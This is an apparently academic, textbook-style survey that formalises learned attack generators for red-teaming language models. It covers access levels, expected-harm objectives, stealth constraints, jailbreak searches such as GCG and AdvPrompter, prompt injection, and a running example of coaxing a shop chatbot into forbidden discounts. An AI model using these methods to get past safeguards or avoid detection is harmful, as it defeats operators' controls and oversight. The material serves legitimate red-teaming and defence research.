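# Learned red-teaming attack generators as optimisation problems over black-box language models

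## What is a learned attack generator, and what can it see of its target?

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it in a structured way, often by attacking it, to find flaws and undesirable behaviour (NIST, 2025). A language model takes in text and returns text, so most attacks on one are prompts that get it to do something its developer meant to rule out. A learned attack generator is a second language model, trained against the first to get better at writing such prompts.

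### Generator, target and judge

Suppose a shop's customer chatbot is forbidden to grant discounts above 10%, and a tester wants to know whether a customer could talk it into 50%. The goal is the unwanted behaviour, "issue a discount code above the limit". The generator receives this goal and writes a customer message, and the target, which is the shop's chatbot, replies. A judge then scores the reply. In this case, the judge can be a few lines of code that check whether the reply contains a code worth 50%. Training then makes the generator more likely to write high-scoring messages, and the loop repeats.

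Bots do fail in this way. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small office shop for about a month. Staff typing into a chat channel talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it gave some stock away, including a tungsten cube. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a trained generator, later got a vending-machine agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind study that trained the first such generators, describes a loop with three stages: generate test prompts, collect the target's outputs, and use a classifier to pick out the harmful ones. The paper leaves the choice of classifier open, so it could be a model that recognises offensive text or a short program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number. For the many goals that are vaguer than these,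 the judge is usually another language model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a setup in which one model writes a scoring rubric for each goal and another applies it. In one variant, the target itself did the judging.

The target is the whole system that answers the prompt, which often includes more than one model. A deployed bot may have a filter that screens incoming messages, another that screens replies, and hidden instructions from the operator. An outsider who gets a refusal cannot tell which of these produced it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list this among the drawbacks of testing from outside, since outside testers cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

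### What the attacker can see

The attacker (the person or organisation that runs the loop) has full control of the generator, because training changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. How much the attacker learns from a failed prompt depends on their access to the target, which varies.

White-box access means having the target's weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which give the rate at which some measure of success would change if each number in the input changed slightly. This is very powerful on images, because the attacker can adjust every pixel slightly in the helpful direction. Text is harder to adjust because a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. As *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) explains, gradients can still suggest which tokens to try, and this guides a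 search through possible prompts. Researchers disagree about how useful this guidance is. Casper and colleagues list gradient-guided searches among the state-of-the-art attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current gradient methods unreliable on language models and recommends working directly with text.

With less access, the attacker can't see the target's weights but can read token probabilities, the chances the target assigned to each possible next token. These still provide a graded signal. Suppose two messages to the shop bot both get a polite refusal every time. The attacker might see from the probabilities that an agreeing reply has a one in a thousand chance after the first message and four in a thousand after the second. It then builds on the second message.

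With black-box access the attacker can only send prompts and read outputs. The two messages now look identical, and the attacker would need a couple of thousand replies to each to get even modest evidence of the difference between one in a thousand and four in a thousand. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) worked under these conditions. Its testers used the models' standard interface and had no access to weights, log probabilities (the same token probabilities on a logarithmic scale) or internal state. Black-box attackers can still get a richer signal by building an attack on an open model whose weights they hold, then trying it on the closed one and hoping that it transfers.

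Researchers use these labels less consistently than this ladder suggests. Paulus and colleagues use "graybox" to mean access to log probabilities only. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts log probabilities as grey-box access, but it includes internal activations and fine-tuning, which are much stronger forms of access. Nasr and colleagues treat log probabilities as black-box access, in a variant "with logits" that they distinguish from "generation only". NIST classifies attackers by what they know, so an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters counts as gray-box. A claim that a method "works in the black-box setting" therefore needs checking against the access the method uses. From here on, "black-box" is used in the strict sense that the attacker can only send prompts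 and read outputs.

Even strict black-box access varies. NIST points out that some forms of query access give the user more control over generation than others, such as the ability to set the temperature, which governs how random the replies are. An outside evaluator with a contract may get much more access than a customer. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access the option to switch off safety classifiers, read the model's raw reasoning, or query a version that never had harmlessness training.

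Black-box access tells an attacker less than the stronger positions do, but it is worth studying mostly because it is what real attackers have. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to analyse white-box attacks. Casper and colleagues argue that a white-box audit finds more problems even in a system the public can only use as a black box, and that no finite number of queries can guarantee good behaviour without further assumptions. Both points seem right to the extent that the first concerns what an outsider could do now and the second concerns what the system could ever do.

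### Three ways to get an attack

People can write attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues, who recruited more than 500 participants for an online competition, think human red-teamers are still the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. They also note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that people vary in skill. Perez and colleagues had earlier objected that hand-written tests are few and cover only the failures somebody thought of.

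A program can instead search separately for each prompt. It starts from some text, changes it, checks whether the result did better, and repeats. The changes may come from gradients, random edits, or another language model that suggests rewrites. This can work well, but when the shop's tester moves on from discounts to free delivery, the program has to start the search over. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a widely used gradient-guided search, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a 20-token suffix.

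A trained generator pays most of its cost in advance. During training it too sends a great many prompts to the target, but what those attempts teach stays in its weights. Given a new goal, it writes a prompt the way any language model writes text, one token after another. Paulus and colleagues put the time at one or two seconds for their generator, against 20 minutes to several hours for the searches they compared it with. (Their training procedure reads the target's log probabilities, so it is not black-box in the strict sense, though the finished generator needs no access to the target to write a prompt.)

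An ordinary language model prompted to write attacks is easily confused with this third kind. It can read the target's last refusal and try something else, which makes it another search method. It is not "learned", however, because that term refers to a change in the generator's weights. The prompted model's weights stay fixed, so each new run starts from the same place.

Speed matters to developers largely because they need many attacks. One message that unlocks the 50% discount shows the shop that a vulnerability exists, but gives little indication of how many other messages would also work. A patch against that one wording may not stop the others. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore call for an attacker that can produce many different successful attacks, and say explicitly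 that finding a single one is not the aim.

The other use for a large volume of attacks is defence. A developer can collect successful attacks, pair them with the replies the target should have given, and train the target on the result. Paulus and colleagues do this with their generator's output. OpenAI says it built its system partly because human red-teaming exercises yield valuable examples, but not in the quantity or variety that training requires. A one-off attacker needs only one prompt that works, but a generator used for training must produce varied attacks, because a thousand slight rewordings of one prompt are nearly useless as a training set.

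### Notation and definitions

Papers on this subject do not share their letters. Perez and colleagues write $x$ for the prompt, Beutel and colleagues write $p$, and Paulus and colleagues keep $x$ for the harmful request and call the text added to it $q$. One set of symbols is enough:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | goal | "issue a discount code above 10%" |
| $x$ | prompt | the customer's message |
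| $y$ | output | the bot's reply |
| $T(y \mid x)$ | target: the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ | the bot with its filters and hidden instructions |
| $J(g,x,y)$ | judge: a score from 0 (failure) to 1 (success) | 1 if the reply holds a forbidden code, otherwise 0 |
| $\pi_\theta(x \mid g)$ | generator: the probability of writing prompt $x$ for goal $g$ | the model that writes customer messages |

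The vertical bar means "given", and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, the only thing in the table that training changes. Some generators, including those of Perez and colleagues, have a single goal fixed in advance instead of taking one as input, so we can drop $g$ for them.

Both $T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are probability distributions over text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the probability of a whole string is the product of these along its length. For a prompt made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$,

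$$\pi_\theta(x \mid g)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(x_i \mid g, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The generator produces a prompt by sampling tokens from these probabilities, so the same goal can lead to a different prompt each time. The target's reply to the same prompt can also vary.

Because replies are random, a prompt has no single score. It has an average one, which mathematicians call the expectation and write $\mathbb{E}$. The expected judge score of a prompt is

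$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J(g,x,y)\big]=\sum_y T(y \mid x)\,J(g,x,y),$$

that is, each possible reply's score weighted by how likely the reply is. If a message gets the forbidden code three times in ten, its expected score is 0.3. A black-box attacker cannot compute the sum, since $T(y \mid x)$ is hidden. The attacker can only send the message repeatedly and average the scores, and with ten replies the typical error of that average is about 0.15, half the size of the quantity itself.

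Most training methods for generators come from reinforcement learning, which NIST's glossary describes as a model learning to optimise its behaviour according to a reward function by getting feedback from an environment. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward, $r$, is a number that measures how good an action turned out to be. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the language model is the policy, the text it receives is the situation, and the text it writes is the action. In the familiar use of the method, which Lambert (2025) covers at book length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt comes from outside and the reward is for the model's answer. For an attack generator, the action is the prompt, and the reward depends on what a different model, the target, does with it. The target and the judge together act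 as the environment. The reward and the judge's score need separate letters because a designer can add other terms to $r$, such as a deduction for gibberish.

Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_x \pi(x)\log_2\pi(x).$$

If a generator can write only four messages and writes each a quarter of the time, its entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify which one it wrote. If it writes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. If it always writes the same message, the entropy is zero. High entropy does not guarantee the variety a tester cares about, because four equally likely rewordings of one trick also have an entropy of 2 bits.

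The last quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the generator from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x \pi(x)\log_2\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The reference model is a fixed language model, commonly the generator before reinforcement learning, that serves as a standard for ordinary text. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. It is not symmetric, so its direction matters. If the reference writes the four messages equally often, a generator that always writes the same one has a divergence of only 2 bits, even though it never writes the other three. If a generator even rarely writes a fifth message, to which the reference gives probability zero, its divergence is infinite.

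## What is the formal attack problem?

The attack problem starts from the expected judge score introduced above, the average over every reply the target might give:

$$h_g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(g,x,y)\big].$$

This average is the expected harm of prompt $x$ for goal $g$. The term comes from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), which trains a generator to increase expected harm while observing only the target's finished text. When the judge outputs only yes or no, expected harm is the probability that the prompt succeeds.

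When the judge gives graded scores, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, expected harm is still the probability of a harmful reply if the judge is well calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 are harmful. Judges make errors, so this holds only roughly. An average also hides some differences. For example, a message that always gets a half-harmful reply has the same expected harm, 0.5, as one that gets a fully harmful reply half the time and a refusal otherwise. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that other statistics are possible, but choose the mean because it is simple to optimise and easy to interpret.

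Many attacks have optimised something other than the objective in this definition. A popular choice is to maximise the probability that the target opens its reply with a fixed agreeing phrase. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, Gemma 1.1 7B had a better than 60% chance of opening as the attacker wanted, but then finished the reply harmlessly. When they replaced the agreeing phrase with expected harm as the objective and kept the rest of the GCG search unchanged, its success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 8B and rose from 2% to 50% against a defence called circuit breakers. Their method uses the target's gradients, so a black-box attacker can't copy it but can still make the mistake of optimising for an opening phrase instead of harm.

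### Three versions of the problem

Write $\mathcal{X}_g$ for the set of prompts the attacker may use. The worst-case version of the problem is to find the single most harmful one:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}_g} h_g(x).$$

Geisler and colleagues state the problem this way, and *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula with no restriction on the prompt. The formula is meant to measure the target. If the maximum is 0.02, no permitted prompt succeeds more than 2% of the time, which is a much stronger conclusion than anyone could draw from failed attacks. But a search yields only the best prompt it found, and that prompt's success rate is a lower bound on the maximum. A search can therefore prove that a target is weak but not that it is strong.

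The threshold problem is to find any permitted prompt with $h_g(x)\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is chosen in advance. This is usually the problem a real attacker faces, and it is also the one facing a tester who only has to show that a vulnerability exists. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple form, in which the model returns one output per prompt and the attack succeeds if the judge returns 1.

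With a random target, the right $\tau$ depends on how often the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work an example: a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. A customer who can open as many new chats as they like may therefore be content with $\tau=0.01$. A customer whose account locks after one odd message needs $\tau$ close to 1. (Papers also set thresholds on the judge's score for a single reply, such as the 0.8 in *All you need to break LLMs*. That threshold decides what counts as one success, whereas $\tau$ concerns how often successes occur.)

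The set version asks for every permitted prompt above the threshold:

$$S_g(\tau)=\{x\in\mathcal{X}_g : h_g(x)\ge\tau\}.$$

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines automated red-teaming in nearly these terms. The set matters most to a defender. Suppose three kinds of message get the forbidden code out of the shop's bot 90%, 60% and 55% of the time, and $\tau$ is 0.5. Someone solving the worst-case version reports only the 90% message. After the shop patches it, the bot's worst case is still 60%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this pattern in two families of attack, where the best single configuration failed on harmful requests that other configurations of the same attack got through.

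Nobody can list the set in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The size of the set wouldn't mean much either, since a message that works will probably also work with an extra comma. A defender wants a sample from the set whose members differ in ways that matter, and the formula for $S_g(\tau)$ has no term for such differences.

All three versions concern a single goal, but a claim about a whole system requires averaging over goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this average means little until it is specified. Their "probabilistic threat model" has three components: a success criterion, a distribution from which goals are drawn, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The judge stands in for the criterion. The conditions determine $\mathcal{X}_g$, which is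 still unspecified.

### The constraints on a prompt

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed a tidy way to write such conditions. An attack on a text classifier has a goal function, which is true if the attack achieved its aim, and a list of constraints, each of which is true or false of the altered text. The attack counts only if all of them are true. The same scheme suits prompts, with five requirements:

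| Requirement | Constraint | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt keeps the goal | $I(g,x)=1$ | the message tries to get a real discount issued |
| It reads as natural text | $\mathrm{PPL}(x)\le\gamma$ | a customer could have typed it |
| It uses only the attacker's channel | $x\in\mathcal{C}$ | it fits in the chat box and leaves the operator's instructions alone |
| The search stays within budget | $N\le B$ | the attacker sends at most $B$ messages in total |
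| It escapes detection, where that matters | $\Pr(\text{alarm})\le\delta$ | the shop's staff get no alert |

Boreiko and colleagues require the attack prompt to have the same intent as the harmful request it started from. The judge enforces part of this requirement, because a reply about something else should score zero, but it can't always enforce all of it. If a customer types a made-up 50% discount code and asks a shop's bot to repeat it, a judge that looks for a code in the reply will record a success, even though the shop has issued nothing. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of case, a request to repeat harmful text, as an example of a trivial attack that reveals no new vulnerability. A judge that receives only the goal and the reply, as in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, can't detect the trick, because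 the evidence is in the prompt. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) dealt with a similar problem by banning words. When the aim was to make an image generator draw dogs, the attacker could not use "puppy", "labrador" or a dog emoji.

**Natural text.** Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Boreiko and colleagues use about the simplest model there is, which predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. For $n$ tokens,

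$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\left(\prod_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{P(x_i\mid x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

If every token had a one in 100 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and rejects the prompt if the perplexity of any window exceeds 38,276, a lenient limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. It stopped standard versions of GCG and of a random-search attack called PRS. Versions rebuilt to stay under the limit recovered most of the attacks' effectiveness. Across ten models, the rebuilt PRS had an average success rate of 82%, compared with 89% for the original without the filter.

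Other constraints lower the success rate much more. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The swaps were meant to preserve meaning, but when human readers were asked whether they did, the average rating was 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". With limits strict enough to satisfy readers and a grammar checker, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Preserving the meaning of a particular sentence is probably a far tighter requirement than resembling text in general, which would explain why the two filters had such different effects. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the constraints. TextFooler had reported better results than an earlier attack, for example, but Morris and colleagues found that the earlier attack had the better search method and that TextFooler had used looser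 constraints.

In *DoubtProbe* (2026), the **channel** is the user's input box. Boreiko and colleagues also bar the attacker from writing the start of the model's reply, removing the operator's instructions or changing the format that separates one speaker from another. In one setting that Maus and colleagues study, the attacker can only put a few tokens in front of a prompt that someone else has written. In the notation used here, the operator's instructions belong to the target $T$, so $x$ covers only what the attacker supplies, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of strings the channel can carry.

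Unlike the other constraints in the table, the query budget $B$ applies to the search as a whole, so no one can tell from reading a prompt how many attempts it took to find. *All you need to break LLMs* gives almost every attack it compares 512 target replies per goal, and Maus and colleagues allow 5,000 prompts for their easier image tasks and 10,000 for the hardest. For a trained generator, $B$ is ambiguous until someone decides whether it includes queries made during training.

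**Detection.** The detection constraint covers consequences beyond a blocked reply, such as a locked account or a staff member reading the log. It may depend on the whole series of queries, since a thousand odd messages are more likely to be noticed than one. A filter that replaces a harmful reply with a refusal needs no separate constraint, because it is part of the target and already lowers $h_g(x)$.

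Some attackers don't need to hide what they are doing from people. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone illegally streaming a boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The viewers can see that the picture has been cropped and don't mind, so the stream only has to fool the filter. By contrast, an advertisement that secretly issues commands to a voice assistant would have to sound innocent to anyone in the room. An evaluation would underestimate the danger if it required stealth for the boxing stream, and overestimate it if it ignored stealth for the advertisement.

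### Why one bound is enough for images

Research on attacking image classifiers mostly gets by with a single constraint. The attacker starts with a correctly classified picture $x$ and looks for an altered picture $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong, subject to

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any one pixel value. A common limit is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formalises the attacker's power as the set of allowed changes, and uses this bound as its main example.

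A single numerical limit on how much a picture may change covers several rows of the table. A barely changed picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the correct label stays the same and the classifier's new label is an error. The altered picture also looks natural if the original did, and a person is unlikely to notice the change. A program can check exactly whether the change is within the limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such a precise limit makes robustness a well-defined quantity, the worst error within the limit, averaged over pictures.

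None of this applies well to prompts, because small changes to a text are visible and can reverse its meaning. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare: changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" alters only a few letters but changes the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

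A prompt attack also has no original input from which to measure the change. Maus and colleagues observe that attacks on classifiers modify a clean example, whereas an attacker writes a prompt from scratch. The plain harmful request could serve as the starting point, but the best attack may look nothing like it, and there is no reason to forbid that.

The most fundamental reason seems to be one given by Rando and colleagues. A classifier's right answer depends on its input. If an attacker replaces the cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the answer is correct, so the rules must require the cat to stay in the picture. But some chatbot outputs are unacceptable whatever the input. The shop doesn't want to give away half its revenue in response to any message, so limiting how far the customer's message may differ from some original would exclude attacks the shop cares about.

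Boreiko and colleagues try to supply the missing standard with a perplexity limit. Anyone can calculate it with little compute, and it doesn't depend on the target. But it replaces only the "natural text" row. It doesn't measure whether the prompt keeps the goal, and a fluent message can still look suspicious.

Gilmer and colleagues argued that the standard bound in image research matched hardly any real attacker, since someone trying to fool a system can usually submit any picture they like. They proposed choosing from a range of rules, from changes no human could detect, through changes that preserve the content, to unconstrained input. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the bound is a poor match for real threats but defended it as a useful exercise, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Text has no comparable minimum test, so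 researchers have to choose constraints for each study of prompts, and studies with different constraints are solving different problems.

### Estimating expected harm by sampling

Even with the constraints settled, a black-box attacker can only estimate $h_g(x)$, by averaging the judge's scores over $n$ replies:

$$\hat h_g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(g,x,y_i).$$

Maus and colleagues define an adversarial prompt as the permitted prompt with the lowest expected loss, where the loss is a score the attacker wants to reduce. This is the worst-case version of the problem with the sign reversed. They then explicitly replace the expectation with an average over $n$ sampled responses and minimise that average using search methods that need no gradients. They report that even with $n=5$, each evaluation can take several minutes.

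The average is right in the long run, but with few samples it is very noisy. For a yes-or-no judge and a prompt that succeeds with probability $p$, its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $n=10$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.025}\approx0.16$. About a third of the time, ten replies to such a prompt will include three or fewer successes, or seven or more. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. At $p=0.5$, an error of 0.05 takes 100 replies, and an error of 0.01 takes 2,500.

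Searching makes the noise worse because it keeps the prompt that scored best. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 prompts, all of which truly succeed half the time, and samples each ten times. The chance that a given prompt scores ten out of ten is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. The attacker would then report a 100% success rate for a prompt whose true rate is 50%. Testing the winner again on fresh replies corrects this, but uses more of the budget. A budget of 512 queries covers 512 prompts tried once each, or 51 prompts tried ten times each.

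Researchers usually measure a generator's success rate by trying each of its attacks once. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks and sent each one to a target 50 times, with a fresh random seed each time, for 19,200 trials in all. They used the repeated trials to estimate each attack's probability of success, which they call its discoverability. Most of the attacks had a discoverability near zero, while a smaller group succeeded fairly often.

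An average success rate doesn't show how success is distributed across attacks. Suppose one generator's attacks each succeed 20% of the time, while a fifth of another's always succeed and the rest never do. If each attack is tried once, both generators score 20%. With $\tau=0.5$, none of the first generator's attacks solves the threshold problem, but a fifth of the second's do. If the attacker can send each message ten times, however, about 89% of the first generator's attacks succeed at least once, compared with 20% of the second's.

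Freenor and colleagues also used the estimated success probabilities to improve the generator. They picked out pairs of similar attacks with very different probabilities and had a language model use the contrast to revise the generator's instructions. (They didn't change the weights, so this is not a learned generator in the strict sense.) The revised generator did better than one revised in the same way from single tries, where a weak attack that happens to succeed looks the same as a strong one. Even with fifty repeats, the estimate for an attack that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 0.07, so the method can separate strong attacks from weak ones but can't rank attacks with similar success rates. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't account for stealth or naturalness.

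The target's settings also affect these probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies from Llama 2 chat models to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The average chance that a single reply would succeed stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, however, many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from practically no chance to a small one, so the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose. An estimate of expected harm applies to one configuration of the target, and a tester who can't see or fix the settings can't be sure which one.

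A string of refusals is especially easy to misread. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack applied. When they sampled one reply per request, a judge based on Qwen3 classified none as successful. When they sampled 100 replies per request, with the same wording and temperature, it classified at least one reply as successful for half of the requests. One reply per request was too few to detect behaviour the model already had.

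More sampling, which requires more queries, can fix that problem but can't find the worst prompt. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate how a system does on average, but that no such shortcut exists for its worst case. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker can repeat queries to measure how good a given prompt is, but still has to decide which of the $10^{100}$ prompts to try.

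## What does the generator optimise in place of the best prompt?

A search program changes one prompt until it works, whereas training changes the generator's weights, which must then produce prompts for every goal. The formal attack problem concerns one prompt for one goal, so it has to become an average over goals before anyone can train a generator on it. In practice it changes in other ways too. Paulus and colleagues make these changes easy to follow in their work on a generator called AdvPrompter by stating the problem first for a single prompt, then for a universal prompt and then for a generator.

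### From one prompt to a generator

For a single goal, the worst-case problem described earlier is to find the prompt with the highest expected harm. Solving it for 500 goals takes 500 separate searches, and the resulting prompts may have nothing in common.

A universal prompt is cheaper. The attacker looks for one piece of text to attach to every harmful request, whatever the request is about. If goals come from a distribution $D$, and $x$ now stands for the shared text, the problem is

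$$x_{\text{univ}}=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim D}\big[h_g(x)\big].$$

Finding one text that works on many requests takes only one search, though a longer one. Such text is also more likely to work on a model it wasn't built against, so earlier attacks on closed models relied on it. According to Paulus and colleagues, its main drawback is that it can't adapt to each request in meaning or grammar.

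A generator can adapt, because it takes the goal as input. Its weights are chosen to solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\big[h_g(x)\big].$$

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* states this objective for a black-box target, with a fixed list of goals in place of $D$. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same formula for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the target will read. Their generator takes the user's task and the document as input along with the goal, and their judge returns only yes or no.

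The two simpler problems are special cases of this one. If the generator writes the same text for every goal, that text is a universal prompt. If $D$ contains only one goal, the task is to find a single prompt for that goal.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) calls this approach amortisation. A model learns to predict the solutions to many similar optimisation problems, so the computation spent on training is shared across them. Training AdvPrompter against a target with 7 billion parameters took about 16 hours, while competing search methods need 20 minutes or more per suffix (the text added after a request). If the hardware is comparable, the time spent on training is recovered after about 50 suffixes.

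### What AdvPrompter minimises

AdvPrompter receives a harmful request $g$ and writes a suffix $q$. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, doesn't contain expected harm. Instead, it uses a fixed affirmative reply $a$, which agrees to the request and restates it. For a reply of $m$ tokens and a suffix of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g,q)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{1}{t}\log T(a_t\mid g,q,a_{<t})\;-\;\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_t\mid g,q_{<t}).$$

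The first sum is small when the target is likely to give the affirmative reply. Each term uses the probability of one token of that reply, given the tokens before it (written $a_{<t}$). The factor $1/t$ puts most of the weight on the opening, so in a reply of eight tokens, the first token gets 37% of the weight. Paulus and colleagues chose these weights because the first few words strongly influence how a language model continues.

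The second sum, the readability term, equals the number of tokens in the suffix times the logarithm of its perplexity under a fixed reference model. The number $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts relative to attack strength. This term replaces the formal problem's limit on perplexity with a penalty.

A black-box attacker can't compute the loss because it uses the target's token probabilities. Paulus and colleagues therefore trained AdvPrompter against the open model Vicuna-13b, then used its prompts to attack GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These prompts did better than universal suffixes built using the same model.

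The loss also doesn't use a judge, so a target that opens with agreement and then writes something harmless still gets a good score. Geisler and colleagues found the same problem with Gemma. The objective in *All you need to break LLMs* avoids this by scoring the whole reply, but it loses the graded signal from token probabilities.

### Alternating between search and fine-tuning

The obvious way to train AdvPrompter would be to compute how the loss changes with each weight and adjust the weights accordingly. This works badly because tokens can't change by small amounts, and because a change to an early token alters the context for every later one. Paulus and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement learning method. It learned to break a single request but failed on the full training set, which they put down partly to the rarity of successful suffixes. (Later generators do learn from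 rewards alone.)

Their solution was to split the problem in two. They rewrite it as a choice of one good suffix per goal, subject to the requirement that the generator actually writes that suffix. Then they relax the requirement into a penalty. With $\mu$ as its strength, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\sum_g\min_q\big[\mathcal{L}(g,q)-\mu\log\pi_\theta(q\mid g)\big].$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first step holds the generator's weights fixed and searches for a suffix that has a low loss and that the generator is already fairly likely to write. The second step holds the suffixes fixed and updates the weights. $\mathcal{L}$ no longer depends on the weights in this step, so the update only makes the generator more likely to write those suffixes, which is ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

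Each step helps the other. The search takes its candidate tokens from the generator, so its candidates improve as training goes on. Early in training, the search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a slower search also designed to produce readable text. Later it matched AutoDAN and sometimes beat it.

One weakness of the fine-tuning step is that it fits the generator to the text of a good suffix, even though a suffix that differs by one word may fail completely. More generally, Amos points out that a loss measuring distance from a known solution can treat two predictions as equally good when their true objective values are far apart. Such losses also work poorly when a problem has many solutions, as attack problems usually do. The penalty probably helps here because it favours suffixes close to what the generator would have written anyway.

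A suffix's success against the target affects training only indirectly. The procedure stores the best suffixes found so far and gives priority to those that got past the target as well as those with a low loss.

### The amortisation gap

Suppose we could choose the distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid g)$ separately for every goal. For any one goal, the generator's expected harm is a weighted average of $h_g(x)$ over the prompts it might write, so it can't exceed the highest value of $h_g(x)$, and it equals that value when the generator writes only the best prompt. Training an unrestricted generator would therefore solve all the single-goal problems at once.

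A real generator has one set of weights for all goals, and an adjustment that helps with one goal may hurt another. The amortisation gap is what it loses compared with the best prompt for each goal:

$$\text{gap}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_x h_g(x)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\big[h_g(x)\big].$$

Take two equally common goals and three possible prompts, with these probabilities of success:

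| Prompt | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Prompt A is best for goal 1 and prompt B is best for goal 2, so separate searches average 0.85. The best universal prompt, C, averages 0.6.

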